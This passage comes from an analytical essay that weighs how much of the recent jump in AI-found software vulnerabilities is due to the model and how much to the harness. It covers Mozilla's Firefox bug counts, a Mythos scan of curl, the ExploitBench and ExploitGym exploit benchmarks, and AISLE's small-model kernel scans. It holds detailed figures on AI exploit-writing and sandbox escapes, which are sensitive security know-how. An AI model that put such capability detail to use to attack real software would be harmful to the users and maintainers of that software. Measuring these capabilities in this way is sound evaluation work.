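| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | About 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 | 9% |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | 10% |

Excluding the bugs found using Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed about 115 in April. That is roughly four to six times the total for a normal month in 2025 and well above the totals for February and March. Outside reports also increased during those months. So part of April's rise would have happened without the new model, unless working at this pace also led Mozilla to find more of the other bugs.

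The third row comes closest to showing how older models perform in the new harness. In the same pipeline, Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 fixes and all other models for about 37, a ratio of roughly eight to one. But Mozilla hasn't published how many runs each model had. If Mythos Preview had eight times as many runs as the other models combined, it found bugs at about the same rate per run as they did.

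The credit for a bug also depends on which model searched the file first, because a second report of the same bug is a duplicate. The table counts each bug in the month Mozilla fixed it, and some may have been waiting for a fix since March.

The timing is some evidence that the model contributed to the jump. Mozilla already had a working harness with Opus 4.6, yet the big increase came only after it switched to Mythos Preview. This would be strong evidence if Mozilla had run Opus 4.6 across the browser at full scale in March, but it started small and expanded later, on a date it has not published. If the expansion and the switch happened within a few weeks of each other, the monthly totals can't separate their effects.

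### How many bugs should a search find?

The pass@k formula also works for a single bug. If a model has a probability *p* of finding the bug each time it searches the code that contains it, its chance of finding it at least once in *n* independent passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Adding these chances for every bug in the program gives the expected number of distinct bugs:

expected distinct bugs = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

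Both *p* and *n* can vary between bugs. A bug in a file that nobody searches has *n* = 0 and adds nothing to the total, so the formula accounts for coverage as well as repeated effort.

In an invented example, a browser has 400 bugs spread evenly through its code. The old model has a 10% chance of finding each bug per pass. It makes one pass over a quarter of the code, which contains 100 bugs, and finds 10. The new model has a 30% chance per pass and makes three passes over all the code. It finds each bug with a probability of 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, so it finds about 263.

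The announcement would describe a 26-fold increase. Swapping the models fills in the two missing results:

| | One pass over a quarter of the code | Three passes over all the code |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (*p* = 0.1) | 10 | 108 |
| New model (*p* = 0.3) | 30 | 263 |

The new model finds 3 times as many bugs as the old one in the small search and 2.4 times as many in the large one. Most of the 26-fold gap comes from searching four times as much code and making two extra passes. The extra passes multiply the number of bugs found by 2.7 for the old model and by 2.2 for the new one.

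The new model finds 20 more bugs than the old one in the small search and 155 more in the large search. An organisation already running a large search therefore gains far more from a better model than one that isn't, even though the ratio between the models is slightly lower in the large search.

Firefox's jump from 22 to 271 is about 12-fold. In the invented browser, the old model could find 14 times as many vulnerabilities by making four passes over all the code instead of one pass over a quarter of it. The two Firefox totals are therefore compatible with no improvement in the model, and also with a 12-fold improvement if the files, passes and harness were equally productive in both searches.

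*p* also depends on the harness. An agent that can run a test page and see whether the browser crashes will probably find more bugs per pass than the same model without that feedback. Suppose Mozilla's harness would have raised the old model's *p* from 10% to 20%, and the new model's 30% already includes the harness's benefit. The old model would then find 195 bugs in the large search instead of 108, and the new model would find only 1.3 times as many as the old one.

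Extra passes also reduce the measured difference between models. With ten passes over all the code, the original example gives 261 bugs for the old model and 389 for the new one, a ratio of 1.5. If both models can find every bug, the ratio approaches 1 with more passes.

But the old model may be unable to find some bugs. Suppose it can never find half of the 400 and has a 20% chance of finding each of the others. It still finds about 10 in the small search, so the published total would look the same. After ten passes over everything, it finds only 179, and the new model's lead can never fall below a factor of two. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which bugs each model found and how often, not just the totals.

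### Do 22 and 271 count the same thing?

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, argued in April that the two numbers were not comparable. In *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, he compared Mozilla's announcements with its security advisories, which list vulnerabilities under public identifiers called CVEs. The advisory for Firefox 148 credited Anthropic with 22 CVEs, matching the announcement. The advisory for Firefox 150 listed 41 CVEs and credited Claude for only three. He concluded that Mozilla had either changed its unit of counting or announced a figure the public record did not support.

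Mozilla's explanation in May accounts for most of the discrepancy. Mozilla gives each bug reported by outsiders its own CVE but groups bugs found by its staff into "roll-up" CVEs. Three roll-ups in Firefox 150 contained 154, 55 and 107 bugs, a total of 316, which is more than enough to account for the 271. Mozilla's staff had run the search, so there was no reason for the roll-ups to credit Anthropic. Ottenheimer had ruled them out because they credited Mozilla's staff and not Anthropic. The three CVEs that credited Claude came from reports Anthropic had sent a couple of months earlier, separately from the search with Mythos Preview.

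Ottenheimer was right that the unit matters. In Anthropic's chart, the 22 vulnerabilities exceed the total from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 security bugs fixed in a typical month of that year. The charts probably differ because a count of CVEs treats a roll-up of a hundred bugs as one. Comparing 271 bugs with a monthly total of CVEs would therefore exaggerate the increase.

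The severity ratings suggest that the counts of 22 and 271 are comparable. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities (64%) and 180 of the 271 (66%) as high severity. Of the rest of the 271, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. The number of high-severity vulnerabilities rose about 13-fold, slightly more than the total. If Mozilla had padded the second count with trivial bugs, the high-severity share should have fallen.

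Mozilla usually bases a bug's rating on the type of crash and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to attack a user with the bug. This leaves more time for finding and fixing other bugs, and it favours memory errors, which a harness can confirm automatically. If both searches produced mostly bugs of this kind, the rule inflates both counts but barely changes the ratio between them.

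How Mozilla decides what counts as a separate bug may matter more. Ottenheimer suggested that a single mistake repeated in several files might be counted several times. Repeated mistakes can also be counted as one. In one case Vo describes, the agent proposed a correct fix for one place, and an experienced engineer found the same problem in several others and fixed them together. Without a common rule for grouping bugs, a few percent of the difference could come from how they were counted, but only an extreme rule could create a 12-fold gap.

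Ottenheimer also doubted that Claude had found bugs of a kind that older tools couldn't. By his count, 23 of the 25 CVEs credited to Claude in the two advisories were memory errors in parts of Firefox that fuzzers had searched for years, while human researchers were credited with the escapes from the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code. But those 25 are the bugs that Anthropic reported, so they don't include the 271. A sample that Mozilla published later includes several sandbox escapes, which Mozilla says fuzzing rarely finds. Mozilla chose the sample somewhat arbitrarily from bugs found with Mythos Preview and other models, so it doesn't show what share of the 271 were sandbox escapes or whether Opus 4.6 would have missed them.

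### Biases for and against the new model

Mythos Preview searched a browser from which people had already removed many easy bugs. Anthropic's 112 reports led to fixes, and Mozilla's engineers then found more bugs with Opus 4.6. All else equal, this earlier work makes the newer model look worse than it is. In the invented example, removing the old model's 10 finds first would lower the new model's expected total only from 263 to 256. The real effect could be larger because some bugs are much easier to find than others, and the first search removes mainly those.

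Other details may also have lowered Mythos Preview's count. Mozilla used an early version of the model and had tuned the prompts with Opus 4.6. The 271 excludes bugs that Mozilla found in the same effort but fixed in other releases.

But the people had also learned a great deal. In February, Mozilla's staff were still explaining to Anthropic's researchers which findings deserved a report. By April they had an automated system that removed duplicates, tracked the bugs and sent them to the right engineers. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes Grinstead as saying that fewer than 15 false positives in all had got past the checking. Most of them occurred because the agent had changed a setting that ordinary users don't change, and Mozilla updated the harness after each one.

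Screening out false reports before engineers see them raises the number of bugs fixed, even if the model finds no more. Suppose engineers can examine 400 reports before a release. If a quarter of the reports are real, they confirm 100 bugs, and if 95% are real, they confirm 380. Anthropic's researchers ran into this limit on the first day, when new crashes arrived faster than three people could check them. Mozilla also had more people to write the fixes.

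Differences in the code being searched could have raised or lowered the later count. Two releases' worth of new code brought new bugs for the later search to find. But several of the published examples are old, including one that had been in Firefox for 20 years, so new code can't explain the whole increase. If Anthropic's team had already searched the parts of the browser with the most bugs, the rest would yield fewer per file, and four times the coverage would find less than four times as many bugs.

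The 12-fold increase probably overstates the effect of the model. Mythos Preview had fewer easy bugs left to find, but it benefited from a wider search, a more mature workflow and a larger staff. The invented example shows that changes like these can easily outweigh a threefold improvement in the model. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate the size of the overstatement.

### Mozilla's own division of the credit

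Mozilla names two causes, better models and better techniques for running them, and doesn't rank them, but its earlier experiments suggest that the harness was important. Over the past few years it had asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but false alarms were too common to do this at scale. Mozilla says that harnesses able to run tests changed this completely, and that even Opus 4.6 then found an impressive number of complex bugs, though it doesn't say how many.

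It also reports that each model upgrade improves the whole pipeline, because a better model is better at suspecting a bug, writing a test that proves it and explaining the consequences. In the formula, small improvements at each step multiply. If a model becomes 1.4 times as likely to suspect a real bug and 1.4 times as likely to write a working test for it, *p* nearly doubles.

Grinstead splits the credit between model and harness "close to 50-50", according to Lenny's Newsletter. Grinstead worked closely with the system, but no published measurement supports the estimate. It can also be read in two ways. If the 249 extra vulnerabilities are split equally, the model and harness each account for about 125. If the 12-fold increase is split equally, each accounts for a factor of about 3.5, because 3.5 × 3.5 is roughly 12. In that case, improving the model alone would have taken the first search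 from 22 vulnerabilities to 77, a gain of 55 rather than about 125.

A two-part split also doesn't separately count coverage, extra passes or the hundred people who worked on the fixes. Grinstead may be including them with the harness. If so, his estimate attributes less to the harness itself than it appears to.

In a discussion on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, one commenter objected that Mozilla should have run the models on the same code under the same conditions and tested the difference for statistical significance. In *another positive from the blog*, malmedal (2026) replied that Firefox's developers were improving their software and had not set out to do academic research. That is a fair defence of Mozilla, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the two totals to measure progress between model generations.

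### One scan of curl

The same model produced a very different result on curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the first scan with Mythos found one low-severity problem.

Stenberg never used the model directly. After weeks of delays in getting the promised access, he accepted an offer from someone who already had it to run the scan for him, and he received the report on 6 May. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives.

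Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But he pointed out that the first tools had many more easy bugs to find, and that curl is only one codebase.

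The first of these caveats is a serious problem for the comparison. Several AI products had searched curl before Mythos did, on top of years of fuzzing and paid audits, so the remaining bugs were ones they had all missed, which are the bugs with a low *p* in the formula. A later tool could therefore be better than all the earlier ones and still find fewer bugs than the first one did.

The scan also involved much less effort than Mozilla's search. One person ran it once. The report describes agents that read the files in parallel and a main session that checked each suspected vulnerability against the source code. Mozilla's harness rejected false positives by requiring a test that made the program fail, but the report doesn't mention one. If the scan had no such test, that may be why curl's team rejected four of the five supposed vulnerabilities.

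Firefox also has more than a hundred times as much code as curl, so one vulnerability in curl and 271 in Firefox are much closer than they look. If Firefox has 20 million lines, its 271 vulnerabilities come to about 14 per million lines, compared with 6 per million for curl. Mozilla didn't necessarily search all of its code, though, and a rate based on one find is extremely uncertain.

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a new release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, 14 of low and four of medium severity, after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there on 6 May. If most of the others were too, a single pass with a leading model missed most of what researchers found over the next weeks, many of them using their own AI tools. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the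 rate of 2025.

Bugs that AI tools find may also matter less, on average, than bugs that users report. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post about a later AI scanner, Stenberg describes many of the scanner's findings as theoretical problems that no user had run into. A simple count gives these the same weight as bugs that affect people every day.

Nobody gave an older model the same code, harness and number of passes in either project, so the curl scan can't show that Mythos Preview is only slightly better than its predecessors, any more than the Firefox totals can show that it is 12 times better. The curl scan probably understates the improvement, because others had searched the code first and the scan was brief, while the Firefox totals probably overstate it.

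### A rerun that could settle it

The easiest way to improve the comparison would be for Mozilla to publish the number of runs and tokens that each model used in its pipeline. Readers could then compare fixes per run instead of the totals of 308 and 37. The comparison would still be rough, because Mozilla didn't assign files to models at random and one model may have searched the files after the other.

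Mozilla could run a better test by restoring the code from before the fixes and giving Opus 4.6 the files that contained the 271 vulnerabilities, with the same harness and budget that Mythos Preview had. Mozilla has written that swapping models in the pipeline is trivial, so the test would mainly require tokens and time to check the results.

Mozilla would also have to rerun Mythos Preview on those files, because a list made from one model's successes favours that model. In the invented example, the new model found 263 bugs in three passes. In three fresh passes, it would find only about 173 of them again, while the old model would find 71. The correct ratio is 173 to 71, or 2.4, whereas comparing the original 263 with 71 would give 3.7. The list would still leave out bugs that only the old model can find, so Mozilla should add bugs from fuzzing, outside reports and its runs with other models.

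The full experiment would search for unknown bugs as well. It would need one copy of Firefox from before Anthropic's first reports, the original weights of both models, and both harnesses, Anthropic's from February and Mozilla's from April. The experimenters would group the files by risk score, draw a random sample from each group, and run every combination of model and harness five times on each sampled file. Every run would have the same token limit, and the experimenters would log when it found each bug so they could draw capability curves. The agents would have no internet access, because many of the fixes are now public.

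Engineers would then sort the findings from all the runs together, without knowing which model or harness produced them. They would merge findings that came from the same underlying mistake and apply one set of severity rules. Each bug would have a score out of five for each of the four combinations of model and harness. For example, Opus 4.6 might find a bug once in the old harness, and Mythos Preview might find it four times in the new one. From these scores, anyone could estimate *p* for each combination, see which bugs the old model never found, and calculate what either model would find with more passes or wider coverage.

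About 30 bugs would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the invented example, where three passes find 27% of the bugs with one model and 66% with the other. Estimating the size of the difference precisely would take more. Assuming that the models find or miss each bug independently, the 95% interval around the ratio of those rates, 2.4, would run from about 1.7 to 3.4 with 100 bugs and from about 2.0 to 3.0 with 271.

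## Would older or smaller models have done as well with the same setup?

Older Claude models did far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits (working attacks based on a known vulnerability), even when testers kept most of the setup the same. The answer is less clear for finding vulnerabilities. Small, cheap models have found some of the bugs Anthropic highlighted when it introduced Mythos Preview, but they had a lot of help, and most also raised false alarms.

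### Four tests that change the model

Almost everything changed at once in the search that found Mozilla's 271 bugs. Four other cybersecurity tests from April and May 2026 are much closer to a controlled comparison. Anthropic ran two of them on its own models and described them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). University researchers led the design of the other two, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). The co-authors of *ExploitGym* include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

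| Test | Older or smaller model | Mythos Preview | Matched | Not matched or not stated | Who ran the Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for known Firefox 147 bugs | Opus 4.6: 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes | Bugs, simplified browser, number of attempts | Tokens per attempt | Anthropic |
| Search of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects | Opus 4.6: complete control of no programs | Complete control of 10 programs | Projects, one run per entry point | Tokens and time per run | Anthropic |
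| ExploitBench, 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Opus 4.7: 0 full exploits | 18 full exploits | Harness, prompt, 300 turns, three runs per bug | Cost per run ($30 against $204) | Accounts differ |
| ExploitGym, 898 known bugs | Opus 4.6: 15 successes | 157 successes | Version of Claude Code, reasoning setting, two hours, one attempt | Possibly the prompt | Anthropic |

### Exploits for Firefox

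The Firefox test reuses vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found. Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for each one and later repeated the test with Mythos Preview. The target was a simplified part of Firefox without the sandbox or other defences, so a success in this test isn't a working attack on a real user's browser.

hugobowne, in *Firefox 147*, summarises the more detailed results in Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the model. Each model made five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 attempts in total. The percentages in that summary give the first two rows below. The last row comes from hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

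| What one counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits | 2 | 181 | 90 |
| Full or partial successes | 38 | 210 | 5.5 |
| Different bugs used | 1 | 4 | 4 |

According to kenhuangus, Mythos Preview settled on the same two bugs in nearly every attempt, even when it started from different crashes, so the 181 successes are not 181 different exploits. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, the model's overall success rate was still 85.2%, a figure that appears to include partial successes.

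Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is hard to explain just by longer runs that use more tokens. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8% of its attempts, so it would need about 160 independent attempts to have the same chance of a full exploit as Mythos Preview has in one. A new harness can't explain the lead either if Anthropic repeated the test as described. Most of the gain on these bugs therefore comes from the model. But there were so few usable bugs that the 250 attempts are a poor guide to how large the gain would be on others.

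### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

In Anthropic's second test, each model gets one run at each entry point (a place where a program accepts input) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the first step and about 100 at the second. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two steps combined. Each older model reached the third step once and got no further.

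This design holds coverage and the number of passes constant, which the published accounts of the Firefox searches don't report. In the formula for the expected number of bugs, *n* is always 1, so the ratio of the totals reflects the models' average chance of success per pass. Mythos Preview caused 2.2 to 2.4 times as many low-level crashes as the older models, or 3.4 to 4 times as many if the first-step counts already include the second step.

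Both ratios are far below the 12-fold increase in Firefox vulnerabilities. The sweep counted crashes in a thousand other projects, not vulnerabilities in one browser, so we can't divide the Firefox increase by either ratio to get the effect of Mozilla's harness and workflow. But the sweep does make it more plausible that changes to the harness and workflow produced much of the Firefox increase. We can't tell from it whether Opus 4.6 would catch up after several more passes, because each model made only one.

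### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley give an agent a known bug in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and the developers' fix for it. They leave V8's own sandbox on. The agent has 300 turns, and a program checks how far the agent gets towards running code of its choice. The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. "Coaching" means the harness sends the model extra messages, such as telling it to keep working when it stops early.

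| Stage | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with coaching | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 24 | 27 | 32 | 37 |
| Gains limited control inside the sandbox | 12 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Gets past the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Runs code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Opus 4.7 triggered about two-thirds as many bugs as Mythos Preview, but it got past the sandbox with none of them. A modest difference in finding bugs can lead to a huge difference in exploiting them, partly because an exploit needs several steps to work in sequence. If one model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, it completes all five 59% of the time. If another has a 50% chance at each step, it completes all five 3% of the time, so a ratio of 1.8 at each step becomes a ratio of 19 overall.

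The harness mattered more at the middle stages than for full exploits. At the third stage, coaching raised GPT-5.5 from 13 bugs to 22 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. It also reduced Mythos Preview's full exploits from 18 to 16. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 fully exploited one bug, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run. Lee and Brumley conclude that the harness effect is small compared with Mythos Preview's lead of 18 bugs. That is fair for full exploits, but at the third stage, coaching both models shrank Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 22 bugs to 15.

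Lee and Brumley limited turns because a spending limit would penalise more expensive models, but a buyer might prefer the spending limit. Three Mythos Preview runs cost about as much as 21 Opus 4.7 runs. Opus 4.7 produced no full exploit in 246 runs, with and without coaching, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2% per run. Even at that rate, 21 runs per bug would fully exploit only about nine of the 41 bugs. Mythos Preview would therefore probably still lead at equal cost, though perhaps by less.

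More turns would probably not have rescued the other models, since their failed runs stopped with widely varying amounts of the budget left.

Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the experiments themselves, using credits from Anthropic, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. The difference matters less with automatic grading than it would with human judges, but readers should know whether a developer ran its own model.

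### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets an input that triggers the bug, but not the fix, and has two hours to find a way to run code that the security rules should forbid. An AI judge then checks whether it used the intended bug. The main results are for software with its standard defences switched off.

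Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, while Cheng and colleagues say that all models had the same prompts. If there was a file, its effect would have to be very large to account for a tenfold difference in successes.

The two models' effort was also similar when measured by model calls, which averaged 289 per task for Mythos Preview and 286 for Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview ran for 102 minutes and Opus 4.6 for 67. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, at about 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding at new tasks well after two hours. The gap was therefore smaller under the shorter limit than under the six-hour one.

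The ratio also depends on whether attacks through bugs other than the intended one count. If they do, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 36, a ratio of about six to one instead of ten to one. The researchers then switched the standard defences back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview still solved 45, and Opus 4.6 solved none.

The size of the improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. Mythos Preview solved 22 times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, which solved only seven. A large part of that gap may come from Opus 4.7 giving up too soon. It often decided early that a bug was impossible to exploit, and its runs averaged 14 minutes. It also ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other two Claude models.

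OpenAI's models offer a cleaner comparison between successive releases because both ran in the same version of Codex with the same reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, but even if it had solved all of them, it would have reached only 90.

In this test, the older and weaker models solved few tasks that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 missed. Together, the other five models solved 61 tasks, and at least one of the two leaders also solved 57 of those. The results are good evidence of a large improvement in the ability to exploit known bugs within two hours. They don't show that only Mythos Preview had this ability, because GPT-5.5 came fairly close.

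Anthropic has since reused all four tests and reports in a later system card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on each.

### Small models that see only the right function

Three of these four tests give the model a bug to start from, so they measure exploitation but not the search for bugs. The main challenge to Anthropic's account concerns that search and came from AISLE, a company that has run its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities since 2025.

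In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, gave small models code containing bugs that Anthropic had showcased. For a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, Fort gave each model the faulty function, some explanation of where its data came from, and a request to look for security problems. All eight reported the bug. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

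The models did much worse on a 27-year-old bug in another operating system, OpenBSD, even though the prompt included a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. One of the eight explained the whole fault, and a second explained most of it. The others missed essential parts, and one of them called the code robust.

A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a bug in the repaired function, Fort tested seven models on both the original and repaired code. The models found the bug in every run on the original code, but also reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right in every run on both versions.

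False alarms matter far more when a model has to search a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious bug. A model that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If each report takes an engineer an hour to check, engineers will spend about 100 hours for every real bug they find. In Fort's first test, someone who knew the answer had already selected the buggy code.

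In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much this selection helps. It asked five larger models to find each bug, first in the whole file and then in the function alone, with eight runs each. On the FreeBSD bug, Opus 4.6's main finding described at least part of how the fault works in none of the whole-file runs and in all eight runs on the function. For GPT-5.4, the count rose from two to eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the bug in all eight runs on the function but never explained that part of it.

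OpenBSD was harder here too. Given the whole file, neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 reported the right bug as its main finding in any run. Given only the function, both explained at least part of the bug in every run, but Opus 4.6 explained it fully only once and GPT-5.4 never did.

Semgrep concluded that these models couldn't find the bugs without very revealing hints, but a better harness seems to let them find some. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD bug, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD bug. Neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg or wolfSSL bugs. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc ran the models in OpenCode, whereas Semgrep used a simple prompt. The models were the same, so the different outcomes must come from the harness, the prompts, the selection of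 code or the grading.

Vidoc's result is evidence that an older Claude model could have recognised both bugs if somebody had pointed it at the right code. Anthropic's researchers didn't know in advance that either bug existed. Their search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, although the run that found the bug there cost less than $50. A rerun that starts from the file containing the bug should be compared with that one run, not with the whole search.

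### From one file to a whole kernel

A week after the first test, AISLE published one that included the search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a simple harness that examines each file separately. One model call writes a briefing on the file, a second looks for bugs, and several more review each suspected bug and try to reject it. The model can search the project's text but can't run any code.

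Fort first tested six models on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD bug, with three runs on the original and three on the repaired version. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test, so we can see what happened when the same models worked in a different setup:

| | One call, function only | nano-analyzer, whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Original code: found the bug | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
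| Repaired code: did not report the bug | 5 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

The extra review removed most false alarms, but the models also missed the real bug more often. The rates are rough, with only nine runs in each cell, but they support Fort's view that software around a small model can make up for some of its mistakes. The test did not include Mythos Preview, so it can't show that the small models were as good.

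Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. The team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. One memory error had apparently been in the code for 26 years, and its severity was still under investigation when Fort wrote.

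This scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests together cost under $100 in model calls. That excludes the time people spent on the final review. The coding assistants may also have used more capable models than the small one that made the first pass, in which case the small model didn't do all the work.

These discoveries show that a cheap model in a simple harness can find real, previously unreported bugs in a kernel without being told where to look, but not that it would have found what Mythos Preview found. The famous FreeBSD bug appeared in the single-file tests, and Fort doesn't report whether it would have ranked among the top 40 of several hundred findings. The post also doesn't report any test of nano-analyzer on the showcased OpenBSD bug.

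The choice of model still mattered within AISLE's own harness. Fort also tried the harness on vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. Fort chose one of these for a closer comparison, and GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs while GPT-5.4-nano found it in one. Some of the other bugs were missed by every model.

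### An independent replication

*System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar) ran AISLE's published software with two open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on FreeBSD's whole `sys/rpc/` folder, the part of the kernel that contains the showcased bug. The folder has about 50 files and 20,000 lines. At first, the bug didn't appear on either model's list of accepted findings.

Gemma had described a safety check that the code doesn't contain, so it dismissed the bug during the search, before the reviews began. GPT-OSS-20b reported the bug, but its three reviews returned one "valid" and two "uncertain", which wasn't enough to keep it.

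A single run of each model would have led to the wrong conclusion about what it could do. Gemma originally missed the bug but found it in all 17 further scans of the file, so the miss was rare. GPT-OSS-20b's review kept the bug in 11 of 14 further tries.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 accepted findings, and clearbluejar checked them all against the code. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the bug the test was meant to find. At the same rate per file, a scan of all 35,000 kernel files would produce 21,000 findings. AISLE reported only hundreds, perhaps because it used a different model and because models are more likely to flag code that receives network data than most other kernel code.

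The author then added another stage to the harness, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug. This reduced Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. Gemma's original list didn't include the showcased bug, so the author fed it in separately, and the new stage kept it all five times.

That is a clear example of improving the harness without changing the model's weights. The exercise cost about $12. But the author built the filter after reading the 30 findings and knew which bug it had to keep, so the filter may not work as well on other code. The author also teaches a paid course on building such systems, and so has a reason to want the harness to matter.

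### Is narrowing the search part of the job?

Fort concedes that the first test gave the models a large advantage, and describes the results as an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort replies to critics that a well-designed system narrows the search before the model looks for bugs. Carlini and colleagues also narrow the search, by asking Claude to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs and starting with the highest-rated files. They have another agent check the final reports.

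Fort is right when a company is choosing a complete system. The reply is weaker as a defence of the first test, where a person selected the function because it contained a known bug. A real system would have to find that function among all the other code in the kernel and come up with the hint that Fort supplied for OpenBSD. The kernel scan is much better evidence because it used neither a preselected function nor a hint.

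Fort also argues that many cheap passes can replace a few expensive ones. By the earlier formula, a small model with a 3% chance of finding a bug per pass has a 95% chance of finding it in 100 independent passes. Fort estimates that GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so 100 passes with it might cost no more than one with Mythos Preview. But 100 passes also give every false alarm 100 chances to appear, and no number of passes will find a bug that the model can't recognise.

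AISLE's results are compatible with the exploit tests because none of AISLE's tests involved building a working exploit. When Fort asked the small models to reason about the FreeBSD bug, they sensibly assessed whether an attacker could use it. None found Mythos Preview's solution to a practical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody ran them, so they may not have worked. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on the leading models but considers it less important for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix bugs.

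Both companies benefit from their own explanation. AISLE sells a system that can use many models, so it gains if customers think the system matters most. Anthropic sells models, and a large gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessors makes the model look more valuable and helps justify restricting access to it. Each company also chose the experiment most likely to support its explanation. Anthropic changed the model and kept the setup fixed, while AISLE put weaker models in a setup that helped them.

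The two companies' later results compare whole organisations. Fort says that AISLE found six new vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan had found one. AISLE also says it was credited with five vulnerabilities in an April release of OpenSSL, and Anthropic with one. These counts reflect well on AISLE's service, but they depend on how long each team searched, how many runs it made and which bugs others had already reported.

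A later Semgrep comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, ranks models but doesn't isolate the model's effect any better than the Firefox totals do. It covered one class of access-control flaw, and Mythos came 15th out of 17 configurations in the share of known bugs it found. An older Claude model found 69% more of them at the same precision. But Mythos ran inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of bugs, and an AI judge graded its results while a fixed matching rule graded the others. A buyer looking for that one kind of flaw should still take the result seriously.

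## How should advances in AI mathematics be attributed?

Gains in mathematics should be easier to attribute than gains in security, because a list of mathematical problems has a known length and a computer can check a proof line by line, while nobody knows how many bugs Firefox contains. In practice, developers often announce only the problems a system solved, and they rarely test an older model on the same list.

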